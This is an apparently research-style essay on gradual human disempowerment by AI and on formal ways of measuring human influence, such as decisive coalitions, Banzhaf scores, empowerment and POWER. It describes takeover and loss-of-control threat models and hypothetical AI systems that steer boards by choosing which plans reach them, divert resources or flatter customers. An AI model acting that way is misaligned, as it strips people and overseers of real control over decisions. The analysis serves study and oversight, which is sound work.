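People's need for an AI system can also grow while the software stays the same. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a system that can only give advice, and argues that it gains influence at the rate its user stops second-guessing it. The advice affects that rate, so the harm a single answer could do will keep changing after a pre-launch check has found it to be small. In the benefits office, the drafts might be harmless in the first month, when officials read every line, but decide most claims by the second year.

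Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic is a good real case for the third premise. Smartphones offered a way to find contacts whom an infected person had forgotten or never known. Lazar (2024) recounts in *Automatic Authorities* that the apps could work properly on Apple and Android phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed information to human contact tracers. They gave health authorities no orders, but the authorities needed the protocol, so the companies' choice between privacy and public health applied to everyone. Lazar objects that this choice was not the companies' to make, whether or not they chose well.

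This case partly supports the fourth premise, because an outcome changed without anyone commanding it. But the change was towards privacy, which many people wanted. A case in which the outcome served nobody's purpose would be stronger evidence. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite a widely used American healthcare algorithm that estimated patients' medical needs from past spending. Because less money had historically been spent on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were, and hospitals that relied on it misallocated care without anyone having decided to.

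But people found that error, and they have also reversed others. In 2020 the British government abandoned an algorithm that assigned school grades after a public outcry, and Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". In these cases, AI systems moved outcomes in unwanted directions for a while. There is little evidence of gradual disempowerment, which requires a drift that people either don't notice or can't correct.

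### Who would hold the lever

The third premise uses the phrase "somebody, or something" because people who worry about AI and power disagree about who would hold that power. Some expect it to be the systems' owners, others the systems themselves, and others expect that nobody would hold it and institutions would drift under competition.

Lazar gives the clearest account of how to choose between the first two. He calls automated systems "Automatic Authorities" when people use them to exercise power over others by largely determining what those others may know and have, and what their options are. He measures such power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they touch) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). Even a tiny degree can matter, since someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent may decide the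 election in an evenly divided electorate.

In Lazar's view, if the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they hold the power and the system is a tool. His example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. Before COMPAS, no individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The head of the company that sold it could influence those decisions by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

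Mann also classifies power by its source, which can be ideological, economic, military or political. This classification helps to show how far owners' power might extend. In each area, AI systems could replace people whose cooperation the powerful have needed, including the writers and teachers who spread ideas, as well as workers, soldiers and officials. Political power differs from the other three because people can convert them into it, for example by funding a candidate. The classification identifies possible ways for owners' power to extend, but not how likely they are. It is also separate from the distinction between command and infrastructure, since an army can conquer a province or build its roads.

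The second answer is the systems themselves. Lazar thinks a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. He adds that the system need not be conscious or morally responsible. He regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases, but this is debatable because the companies that run them can retrain or withdraw them.

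Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further by proposing to treat some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. Under their functional test, an entity is an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around its operations and treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They compare this to the way courts and officials came to treat companies as actors without believing that companies had minds. Such systems could hold economic, authoritative and physical power, as well as two kinds of informational power, over what counts as fact and over how people interpret it. For now the informational kinds are the most visible.

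The test helps find places where power operates, but it is too broad. A city's traffic lights pass it, because drivers arrange their behaviour around them, treat a red light as a decision, and cannot override it. Yet few people would call traffic lights a societal actor when a highways department sets the timings. Lazar's condition about effective control excludes them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also argue that an AI system's legitimacy is entirely borrowed from the people who rely on it, and that a system which fails cannot explain itself or promise to reform. They take this as a sign of fragility, but it equally suggests that people could still take the power back in cases like Amazon's, which is some evidence against the proposal's own conclusion.

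Kulveit and colleagues give the third answer, and Sahoo's argument has a similar structure. Firms and states adopt AI systems because their rivals do, and humans lose influence without any person or machine gaining it. Lazar would not call this power, because he reserves the word for a relation between agents and thinks other concepts can describe what social structures do to people. That usage is reasonable, but humans still lose influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control through sufficient disruption even if no AI system gains any. On this view, it makes sense to measure what people can still do, since there may be no one who took over.

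The three answers lead to different predictions about what would happen if somebody intervened, which the table lists for the benefits office. These predictions are inferences, and nobody appears to have tested them.

| Who has the power | The owner decides the software should be more generous | The office switches to another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The owners | Awards rise and stay up | Awards change to suit the new owner |
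| The systems | The owner tries, but awards do not change as intended | Awards change in ways that neither supplier planned |
| Nobody | Awards rise until the owner loses contracts to cheaper rivals, then fall back | Little changes, because every supplier is competing on the same terms |

Passive observation separates them much less well. Suppose the override rate falls from 12% to 2%. The supplier may have tuned the drafts to save money and made them hard to argue with, or the software may have learned to produce whatever officials will sign. Management may have set a target of six minutes per claim because a neighbouring office did. Any of these would produce the same fall, and so would an improvement in the drafts.

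The same ambiguity exists on a larger scale. Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, warned in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi about a small elite gaining control over global decisions. She drew attention to gradual routes to this outcome as well as the deliberate seizure of power that people usually picture. A fall in workers' share of income would therefore be as much an early sign of rule by a few owners as of rule by nobody.

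### Davidson's doubts

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson gives the most detailed criticism of the third answer. He argues that convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI (systems whose behaviour departs from what people want) or end with some humans holding power over the rest. He guesses that a world in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose their influence is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

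Davidson's economic argument starts from wages being only one source of income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, their numbers can grow as fast as anyone can build computers, so competition may push their pay down to the cost of the computing that keeps them running, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax whatever they earned. Davidson accepts that this would concentrate wealth severely, but among humans.

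His political argument is that the few dozen people who lead the main states and AI companies would see their own disempowerment coming if they had truthful AI advisers, and are few enough to make a deal. He asks how, concretely, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would end up powerless. He adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good because people are often selfish or incompetent.

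Jan Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied in the comments on Davidson's post that income from capital depends on property rights, which the state has to enforce, so people without wages rely on the state more than people with them. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry. Kulveit also doubted that formal power would continue to bring real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, although he has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money.

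Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the example of the King. Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to others. The history shows that formal and real power can diverge, but it looks more like a series of takeovers than gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit's better reply was to ask whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, its leaders may end up approving whatever the institution's interests require. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become something close to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officeholders would not notice the first problem and change the systems' goals. One co-author suggested that many would knowingly agree to be rich and powerful for a century and then leave their domain to an AI. Each person who agreed would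 put pressure on the rest, since those who refused would fall behind in the meantime.

Davidson also built the strongest case he could against his own position. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies, hundreds of firms adapting their models, and several rival blocs of states. The AI systems in this world do not seek power, but they divert most of the resources they handle to worthless ends. People are still better off using them than not, so they do, and then adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. Companies gradually stop selling systems that tell customers unwelcome truths. Davidson found this scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

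The disagreement is mostly about whether the last few hundred powerful people would keep their influence. Both sides think that everyone else could lose theirs, so an indicator of ordinary people's influence would be worth having in either case. Davidson's advice to respond to problems as they appear also depends on somebody being able to detect them. The disagreement would matter more for choosing a remedy than for measurement, since rules that break up ownership do little against a drift that no owner controls.

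### Territory, electricity and instruments

The most serious objection from Mann's own theory is that he attributed the independence of states to their central organisation of a whole territory, which companies lack. He wrote that General Motors rules the assembly of cars and some of the economic prospects of its workers, shareholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit. An AI company is far more like General Motors than like a state. An AI system may also have no ruling group behind it with interests of its own.

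This objection defeats a strong version of the argument, since nothing in Mann's theory implies that AI systems or their owners will become independent of society as states did. A weaker version survives because Mann also held that the techniques of infrastructural power are not specific to any kind of organisation. A company can therefore reach into many people's lives through a single function, as Apple and Google did with the contact-tracing protocol. And when a ministry runs on an AI system, the system needs no territory of its own, because the ministry's rules already apply everywhere inside the border, whoever or whatever drafts them.

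A second objection is that dependence is normal. People in rich countries would be in serious trouble within days of losing electricity, but few people think the grid has disempowered them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that delegation need not disempower people if they keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

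Electricity differs from the software in the benefits office partly because it makes no judgements. Current flows to a hospital and a casino alike, while the software sorts one claimant from another. But a power company could still exploit its customers' need by tripling the price or cutting off a town that annoyed it, and regulators exist largely to prevent this. People depend heavily on electricity, but they are protected because they can still change the terms on which they get it.

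The third objection comes from Mann, who noted that a state with great infrastructural power might be "a mere instrument of forces within civil society", with no power of its own to command anyone. By the same reasoning, AI systems could carry out most of a country's administration and do exactly what its people wanted. This objection has no good reply, but the argument does not depend on refuting it. Wide use of AI is compatible with full human control, control by a few owners, or no control at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* allows that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems.

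*Why do we need social singularity?* raises the sociological objection that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies split into factions, organise and sometimes reverse course. The outcry over school grades is an example of such opposition. But opposition only restores influence if it can change something, and a protest against a system that nobody knows how to alter or replace might achieve very little. Whether it would has to be checked in each case.

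### Reach and three things to read beside it

These objections all point to the same conclusion, which is that reach (how much of social life passes through AI systems) proves nothing alone. Three other properties make it interpretable:

- **Dependence** is how costly and slow it would be for people to stop using a system, replace it or do its work themselves.
- **Redirection** is people's ability to change what a system does while they go on using it.
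- **Responsiveness** is how far institutions change what they do when people's wishes change.

This four-part scheme is an inference. Mann's account of infrastructure suggests reach and dependence, and his remark about instruments shows why they are not enough. The idea of redirection comes mainly from *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, which holds that control includes the ability to reset one's goals. Control also requires a working loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. If any part of the loop is missing, there is no redirection. An official who can edit every draft but never learns what happened to the claimants has no way of knowing when to intervene.

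Redirection can be high for a minister while responsiveness to the public is low. For example, the minister may be able to alter a system in an afternoon but have no interest in what voters want. This is the pattern to expect if owners or rulers hold the power. If even the minister cannot alter the system, the other two answers become more plausible.

Measuring responsiveness also requires a baseline, and the useful one is the same agency's past. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the theory of Kulveit and colleagues assumes institutions already serve people well enough for feedback to correct them. If an agency ignored the public before it bought any software, its unresponsiveness afterwards is not evidence about AI.

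GPS, the American satellite navigation system, has enormous reach, and many people and businesses would struggle without it. But the satellites broadcast the same signal to everyone, and each receiver works out its own position. The United States government could switch the signal off, which gives it considerable power, but it could not use the signal to send one driver left and another right. People have little ability to redirect GPS and little need to, because they still decide where to go.

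Navigation apps that use the GPS signal are a different case. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention them because they reroute millions of vehicles. Suppose an app starts sending lorries down a residential street. If residents can complain to the council and the council can get the route changed, the app has great reach but people can still redirect it. If the council has nobody to ask, the residents have lost some influence over their street, even though no one ordered the lorries there. GPS and the app have nearly the same reach among drivers, so a measure of reach would give them similar scores.

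Unlike GPS, a payment network can single people out. Fraud-detection software may freeze one customer's account while the next customer's works normally. Leaving is also difficult, since a shop that drops the network loses customers who carry only its cards, and the customers cannot leave until the shops do. Only some parties can redirect the network. A parliament can pass a law about frozen accounts and a large bank can negotiate, but the owner of a corner shop can do neither. Similarly, in Mann's account, a strong state bargains with dominant groups and not with individuals.

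Automation can also strengthen an existing power without changing any rule. Lazar gives the example of a leased car that stops working when the driver misses a payment. The contract may be the same as before, but the lender used to depend on unreliable debt collection, and now the penalty is certain. This increases what Lazar calls the degree of power, which a survey of how many people lease cars would not measure.

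The last case is a ministry in which an AI system drafts every rule. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The system's reach within the ministry is total, but the rules alone are not enough to tell whether this is a loss of control.

In one version, the minister states a policy, the AI system drafts the rules, and a team of lawyers checks them against the policy and sends a third of the drafts back. The team could write the rules unaided, though more slowly. When voters elect a new government, the next year's rules are visibly different. In this version, the system serves as an unusually fast drafting office, and people have lost nothing important.

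In another version, the minister has one lawyer, who reads perhaps fifty of the three thousand drafts each year. The system also proposes which problems need a rule, so the minister mostly chooses among options it put forward. When a new government arrives with different promises, the rules continue much as before. Every rule still carries a minister's signature, and each may be sensible on its own.

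An outsider could begin to tell the two ministries apart by giving the drafting system a changed policy and checking whether the rules change to match. This would test whether the minister can redirect the system, but not whether the public has any influence, because a system that follows its minister perfectly would pass even in a dictatorship. To test public influence, the outsider would have to compare what people wanted before and after an election with what the ministry then did.

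## Formal measures of who decides

A description is enough to tell a well-run ministry from one that has lost control of its drafting software, but an auditor comparing forty ministries would want numbers. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, is a direct attempt to provide them. Moon and Boudreaux start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions. They look at which groups of people and AI systems could settle a matter by agreeing, and how many humans those groups contain.

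A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle which choices), the size of the minimal ones (how many members have to agree) and their composition (the mix of humans and AI systems).

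### Five seats and a majority rule

Suppose a hospital board of five people approves or rejects proposals by majority vote. Any three members who agree can decide the outcome, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, all made up of humans.

The Banzhaf measure counts how often one member's vote changes the result. In a five-member committee that decides by majority, the other four members can vote in 16 ways. The fifth member's vote matters only in the 6 where they split evenly, so each member scores 6/16, or 37.5%. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes this measure and its main rival, the Shapley–Shubik index, as probabilities that a voter is decisive. The two differ in how they weight the ways the other members can vote.

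Now the hospital starts giving seats to AI systems.

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI | Each member's Banzhaf score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6/16 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 6/16 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 6/16 |

With two AI members, the three humans can still pass anything they all agree on, but if one dissents or is absent, they need an AI vote. With three AI members, no all-human majority is possible, and the AI systems can form a majority of their own. Each seat's Banzhaf score stays the same throughout because it doesn't depend on who or what occupies the seat. The composition of the coalitions does change, mostly early on. The first AI member eliminates six of the ten all-human majorities, although few people would say that humans had lost control of a board with one AI member.

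*Beyond Ability*, a 2026 paper on the logic of what groups can bring about, calls a coalition fully unable with respect to an outcome if it can enforce neither that outcome nor its opposite. The last two humans are in this position because they can neither pass a proposal nor defeat one. But each member of the original board was also fully unable when acting alone, so a fully unable coalition can have some influence. The two humans still matter whenever the AI systems disagree with one another.

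The Banzhaf measure treats all 16 combinations of the other four members' votes as equally likely, as if every member tossed a coin. But three copies of the same model reading the same papers might vote together almost every time. If they always do, they win every vote, and neither human can ever change a result. If the committee instead has two AI members who always vote together, each of the three humans is pivotal in only 2 of 8 combinations, down from 37.5% to 25%, while the AI pair is pivotal in 6 of 8. Counting AI seats without checking how often the AI members vote together could therefore be badly misleading.

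### Smaller boards and the end state

Moon and Boudreaux call the addition of AI members AI enfranchisement. Their model has two other mechanisms, human disenfranchisement and AI agenda control.

Disenfranchisement means that fewer people have a part in the decision. Suppose software takes over the work of two of the hospital's five directors and the hospital abolishes their seats. Any two of the three remaining humans form a majority, and each is pivotal in 2 of the 4 combinations of the others' votes. Their Banzhaf scores have risen from 37.5% to 50%, so an average over the remaining members would suggest an improvement. Every decisive coalition is still entirely human, but the loss is visible in the size of the minimal coalitions, which have shrunk from three members to two.

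Groups can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) models voters who have preferences about who else should vote, and proves that some populations are unstable against removing members under every reasonable voting rule. A smaller board therefore shows that fewer people decide, but it doesn't show whether AI is the cause.

The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Three AI board members who always vote together come close to this, since they act as one member who settles everything. But taken literally, the description also fits a human dictator, or a board of five humans that requires unanimity, because its only decisive coalition is the whole board. Whether the end state represents a loss of human control therefore depends on who is in the coalition.

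Capture is also irreversible only under further conditions. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover power. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many decision processes would be costly and complex. If "all choices" includes the choice of who sits on the board, the first reason follows from the mathematics. The other two depend on staffing, training and software, which a count of coalitions doesn't measure. A ministry could also still dismiss the hospital's board, so capturing that board falls far short of capturing society.

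Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. Changing the voting rule could achieve this without changing who holds the seats. If the board with three AI members needed four votes to pass a proposal, every proposal would need at least one human supporter. The two humans could together block any proposal, but they still could not pass one by themselves.

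To apply the model, someone must be able to list the members and the choices, and must decide what counts as an AI member. An AI system that casts an absent director's vote exactly as instructed would reduce the human share on paper without changing the vote. A director who votes however an AI adviser suggests would still count as fully human. Composition can therefore understate or overstate human control. Overstating it seems more likely in practice, because giving a director an AI adviser is much easier than giving software a seat.

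### Eight plans that never reach the table

Now suppose the hospital's board again has five human members. An AI system studies ten plans for a new wing and passes two to the board, which picks one by majority vote.

Every voting measure has returned to its original value. There are ten minimal coalitions of three members, all human, and each director is pivotal in 6 of 16 combinations. But the directors can no longer choose eight of the ten possible outcomes. This is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the alternatives that reach human decision-makers. Boudreaux considers it the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about options they had never seen. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz similarly argued in 1962 that people exercise power by keeping issues off the agenda as well as by winning votes.

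The choice of shortlist can matter more than the vote. Suppose all five directors would rank the ten plans in the same order. A system that favours the ninth-best plan can offer it beside the tenth, and the board will choose it. The minutes would record a 5–0 human decision. More generally, if directors vote for the plan they prefer, the system can secure any plan except one that would lose a straight vote against each of the other nine.

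Procedure can limit this. Suppose the board may always vote to build nothing, and the directors agree that only three of the plans are better than that. The system can then bring about one of those three plans or no building, so there are four possible results instead of nine. A right to see the rejected plans would limit the system further, if somebody had time to read them.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* covers both votes and agendas by measuring each agent's menu, the set of outcomes the agent can bring about. A decisive voter has a menu of two, yes and no, while a voter who cannot change the result has a menu of one. Outside simple votes a menu can be any length, so if an AI system narrows ten plans to two before a person chooses, the measure includes that drop. But the menu's length is two whether the system forwards the two best plans or the two worst.

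### Influence in bits

In 2005, the AI researchers Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced another measure that responds to the number of available outcomes, which they called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the capacity of the information channel between an agent's actions and what its sensors pick up later. Other versions use the later state of the world instead of sensor readings. An agent has high empowerment if an onlooker who saw only the result could usually work out which action led to it.

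In plain notation,

*E* = the maximum, over all *p*(*a*), of *I*(*A*; *S′*)

*I*(*A*; *S′*) = the sum over *a* and *s′* of *p*(*a*) × *p*(*s′* | *a*) × log₂[*p*(*s′* | *a*) / *p*(*s′*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is how often the agent takes action *a*, *p*(*s′* | *a*) is the chance that this action leads to result *s′*, and *p*(*s′*) is the overall chance of that result. *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the result reduces uncertainty about the action. It is measured in bits, and an agent who can reliably choose between two results has one bit of influence.

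If an agent has *k* actions that each lead reliably to a different result, its empowerment is log₂ *k*. The hospital board has 3.32 bits when it can choose among all ten plans and 1 bit when it can choose between two. If the builders confuse those two plans one time in ten, its empowerment drops to 0.53 bits. If they confuse them half the time, it drops to zero, because the board's choice no longer affects what gets built. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the same limiting case, in which every action leads to the same next state.

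The "maximum" in the formula means that empowerment measures potential influence. The calculation finds the pattern of actions that would have the most informative results, even if nobody would ever behave that way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes this pattern as a device for scoring a situation, "not a model of what the human will do". A board that approves the first plan on every shortlist has as much empowerment as one that debates for a week, as long as it could have chosen a different plan. The measure can help show whether people could resist if they wanted to, but not whether they are paying attention.

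Empowerment is also related to the Banzhaf measure. In a simple yes-or-no vote where four of the five directors vote at random, a proposal passes with probability 11/16 if the fifth director votes yes and 5/16 if they vote no. The difference, 6/16, is the fifth director's Banzhaf score, and the corresponding empowerment is about 0.10 bits. The five directors' individual empowerment scores add up to roughly half a bit, but the board acting together controls a full bit, so adding up individual scores would miss part of the influence that people have only as a group.

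The choice of results to include matters even more. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds this choice into the formula through a "sensor", which picks out the parts of the future that an agent seeks to control. Without such a restriction, a board with no say over the hospital's budget would still have 1,000 bits if it could choose between two paint colours for each of a thousand rooms. Somebody has to decide that budgets matter more than paint, because this cannot be derived from the mathematics.

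### Averaging over goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a measure called POWER while studying whether AI agents would tend to seek power. It averages how well an agent could do across many goals that it might have. Leaving out some scaling terms and the reward for the present state,

POWER(*s*) = the average, over goals *R*, of *V*\*(*s*, *R*)

where *V*\*(*s*, *R*) is the best result the agent could expect from situation *s* if its goal were *R*.

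The measured fall in POWER depends on the assumed spread of goals, even when the hospital, the plans and the shortlist stay the same. Suppose the board wants one particular plan, which is worth 1 while every other plan is worth 0, and each of the ten plans is equally likely to be the favourite. POWER is then 1 with the full list and 0.2 with a fixed shortlist of two, a fall of 80%. If each plan instead has its own value, drawn at random between 0 and 1, the best of ten is worth 0.91 on average and the better of two is worth 0.67, so POWER falls by only 27%.

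*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* objects to this reliance on an assumed spread of goals, and notes that critics see such reliance as the weak point of theorems about power-seeking AI. It also holds that a measure of power should reflect steering rather than luck. POWER does not meet this standard, because in the second calculation a board that received a single plan with no vote would still score 0.5, the value of the average plan.

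The paper's alternative is to measure what a person can still guarantee:

*W* = the maximum, over the person's strategies, of the minimum, over the AI's messages, of the value the person gets

It defines one such value for each goal, so it does not need to weight the goals. For example, someone who wants a result worth 1, and who follows an AI adviser's suggestions 30% of the time without checking, can guarantee an expected value of only 0.7. Similarly, the hospital board can guarantee only the ninth-best plan, because the AI system might offer the two worst.

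The score is the same if the system has always offered the two best plans. This is deliberate, and follows a tradition in political philosophy that regards people as unfree if they are subject to somebody's arbitrary will, even if that person never uses it. *W* is therefore a good measure of exposure but a poor measure of harm, since everyone who trusts a competent doctor also loses some of their guarantee. *W* also leaves many cases unranked, such as a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can, because each can guarantee some things the other cannot.

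### Options that people cannot use

The measures so far assume that people can find the option they want. If the ten plans arrive as structural drawings that no director can read, the board still has 3.32 bits of empowerment, because it could in principle pick any of them. The measure should be lower when people do not understand their options.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, deal with this by counting the goals that people could attain given their limited knowledge and attention. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the later version of the score as

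*I* = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals *g*, of *C*(*g*)²

where *C*(*g*) is the chance that the person would attain goal *g* if they tried, reduced if it would take a long time. Somebody who can attain any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits, as before. Squaring the chances rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, whereas a choice between two coin tosses, which puts four outcomes within reach at a 50% chance each, is worth nothing.

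Long lists of options lower the score if people make mistakes choosing from them. Heitzig and Potham model a person who makes more mistakes as the list grows. With the accuracy setting in their formula at 2, this person finds the plan they want 88% of the time among two options, 60% among six and 20% among thirty. The scores are 0.63, 1.09 and 0.31 bits, so six options score higher than two or thirty. For someone who never made mistakes, thirty options would score 4.91 bits.

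If the board behaves like the person in the model, an AI shortlist that cuts thirty plans to two raises the board's power from 0.31 bits to 0.63, but one that cuts ten plans to two lowers it from 1.02 bits to 0.63. Shortlisting can therefore be help or agenda control, depending on how well the board would have handled the full list. Counting the rejected options is not enough to distinguish the two.

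However, the score treats all goals alike, so the board gets 0.63 bits whether the AI system keeps the two best plans or the two worst. This neutrality is a sensible precaution when designing an AI system that doesn't guess what people want. But it is a serious weakness in a measure of agenda control, because the AI system's power comes from choosing which plans to keep.

Heitzig and Potham point out a related problem. An AI system told to increase people's power might do research and report everything it found. If only AI systems could understand some of the findings, this honest reporting could increase the system's own power more than anybody else's. Publishing a shortlisting program's full technical record might have the same result.

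### From one person to many

Gradual disempowerment concerns populations, and a population's average can rise while most of its members lose influence. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores in a way that prevents this. With their inequality setting at 1, the formula is

*P* = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−*I*)

Two people with 1 bit each have a combined score *P* of 0. If one of them loses that bit and the other goes from 1 bit to 10, their average rises from 1 to 5, but *P* falls slightly below 0. No gain to the second person could make up for the first person losing their last bit of choice. Heitzig and Potham chose their axioms partly to get this result, and accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme. Any way of adding up influence across people, including a plain average, involves a similar value judgement.

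Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) looked for such transfers of influence experimentally in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They built small grid worlds containing movable boxes, two simulated humans (a user and a bystander) and an AI assistant that could shift the boxes. The humans walked towards goals that moved each time they reached them. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment without giving it any information about either human's goals.

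They then calculated the bystander's loss as

*D* = the bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

adding up empowerment over the whole episode. They used the information carried by the actions each human took, where Klyubin's measure takes the maximum over all possible actions. The bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage.

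Nobody in these worlds had to intend harm. Yang and colleagues compare the result to a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to organise their work. Managers surveyed about the assistant would say it is very helpful, so discovering the loss would require studying people who do not use it.

The experiment also separates getting an outcome from influencing it. A bystander might end up in a particular square because another occupant cleared the way, even though the bystander's own moves no longer made any difference. Similarly, a claimant who receives the correct benefit whatever they write on the form has lost influence over the decision without losing any money.

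The results show that the mechanism can occur, but the percentages apply only to the grids. The simulated humans followed fixed habits, so they could not complain, bargain or buy an assistant of their own. *D* also depends on the reference, which might be an assistant that acts at random. In an office, the obvious reference is how the same people worked before the software arrived, but the rooms, staff and workload may all have changed by the time anyone takes measurements.

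### What a real institution could estimate

The measures need very different kinds of evidence.

| Quantity | Evidence an institution could collect | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Size and composition of formal coalitions | Voting rules and a list of members | Who influences the members |
| Whether AI members vote alike | Voting records, or the same test cases given to each system | How they would vote on unfamiliar matters |
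| Share of options removed before people see them | Logs of every option the system considered | Options it never generated |
| Empowerment over one narrow decision | Trials that vary the human choice and record the result | The effects of choices nobody has tried |
| What people can guarantee | Tests with deliberately bad advice or shortlists | Worse advice than the testers thought of |
| POWER, or the number of attainable goals | A list of possible goals and a model of what would follow if people pursued each one | Whether the list and the model are right |

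Formal coalitions are the easiest to count, because counting them takes only the hospital's rulebook and a list of directors. Many institutions do not vote, though. In the benefits office, the official who signs is, on paper, a decisive coalition of one. The office could test whether this holds in practice by running made-up claims through its system, having officials object to randomly selected drafts, and checking whether the final decisions change. This would show whether an objection has any effect, but not how often officials would think to object.

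Agenda control is harder to observe because nobody can see what the board would have chosen if it had also seen the other eight plans. But the hospital could give the full list to one panel of directors and the shortlist to a similar panel, and repeat this over many decisions. If the panels usually chose the same plan, the AI system would mostly be saving time. If they often differed, somebody would have to read the rejected plans to find out whether the longer list had led to better choices or only to more confusion. A separate team could also draw up plans without the system's help, which might uncover options the system never generated.

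Both POWER and Heitzig and Potham's scores are much harder to calculate. The calculation takes minutes for a single vote, but for a country it would require a model of how courts, firms and ministries would respond to millions of people pursuing goals that most of them don't have. Heitzig and Potham leave estimation at scale to later work, and warn that a convenient but inaccurate model of the world or of human behaviour could lead to wishful thinking. An AI company estimating its own product's effect on human power would have an obvious motive to choose such a model.

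Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human share of decisive coalitions over time, since each change may look harmless by itself. They also want researchers to design benchmarks for how AI systems affect human decision-making, which existing evaluations of capability, safety and alignment leave out. Boudreaux told RAND that his team is working on "agency audits" for this purpose. He suggested tracking how much time people have to decide, how many kinds of task an AI system handles, and how often people override it. These are far easier to record than the formal quantities, but they are only loosely connected to the model. For example, giving a director twice as long to decide does not add any options if the only choice is between the two worst plans.

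## How much of social life passes through AI

Reach is the easiest of the four properties to count. Statistical agencies ask firms whether they use AI, AI companies analyse what their customers do with it, and governments publish lists of their own systems. Reach is also the easiest to misread, because adoption figures for the same country in the same season can differ by a factor of four.

### Counting the firms that use AI

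Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 firms and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. For the period ending 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averages six recent surveys and finds that large firms use AI more, with 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees using it, against 21.1% of those with five to nine.

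*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the Bureau's figures for AI use as 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot only for its accounts now counts. The measured rate jumped to about 18%. Under the broader question, it then rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months. That rise is better evidence of real growth than the almost sevenfold increase since 2023, which partly reflects the change in the question.

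The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The question still includes the old name, and the share of firms answering yes hardly moved. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "do not know" has risen to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused this. If a quarter of firms say yes and 13.9% do not know, the true rate could be from about 25% to 39%.

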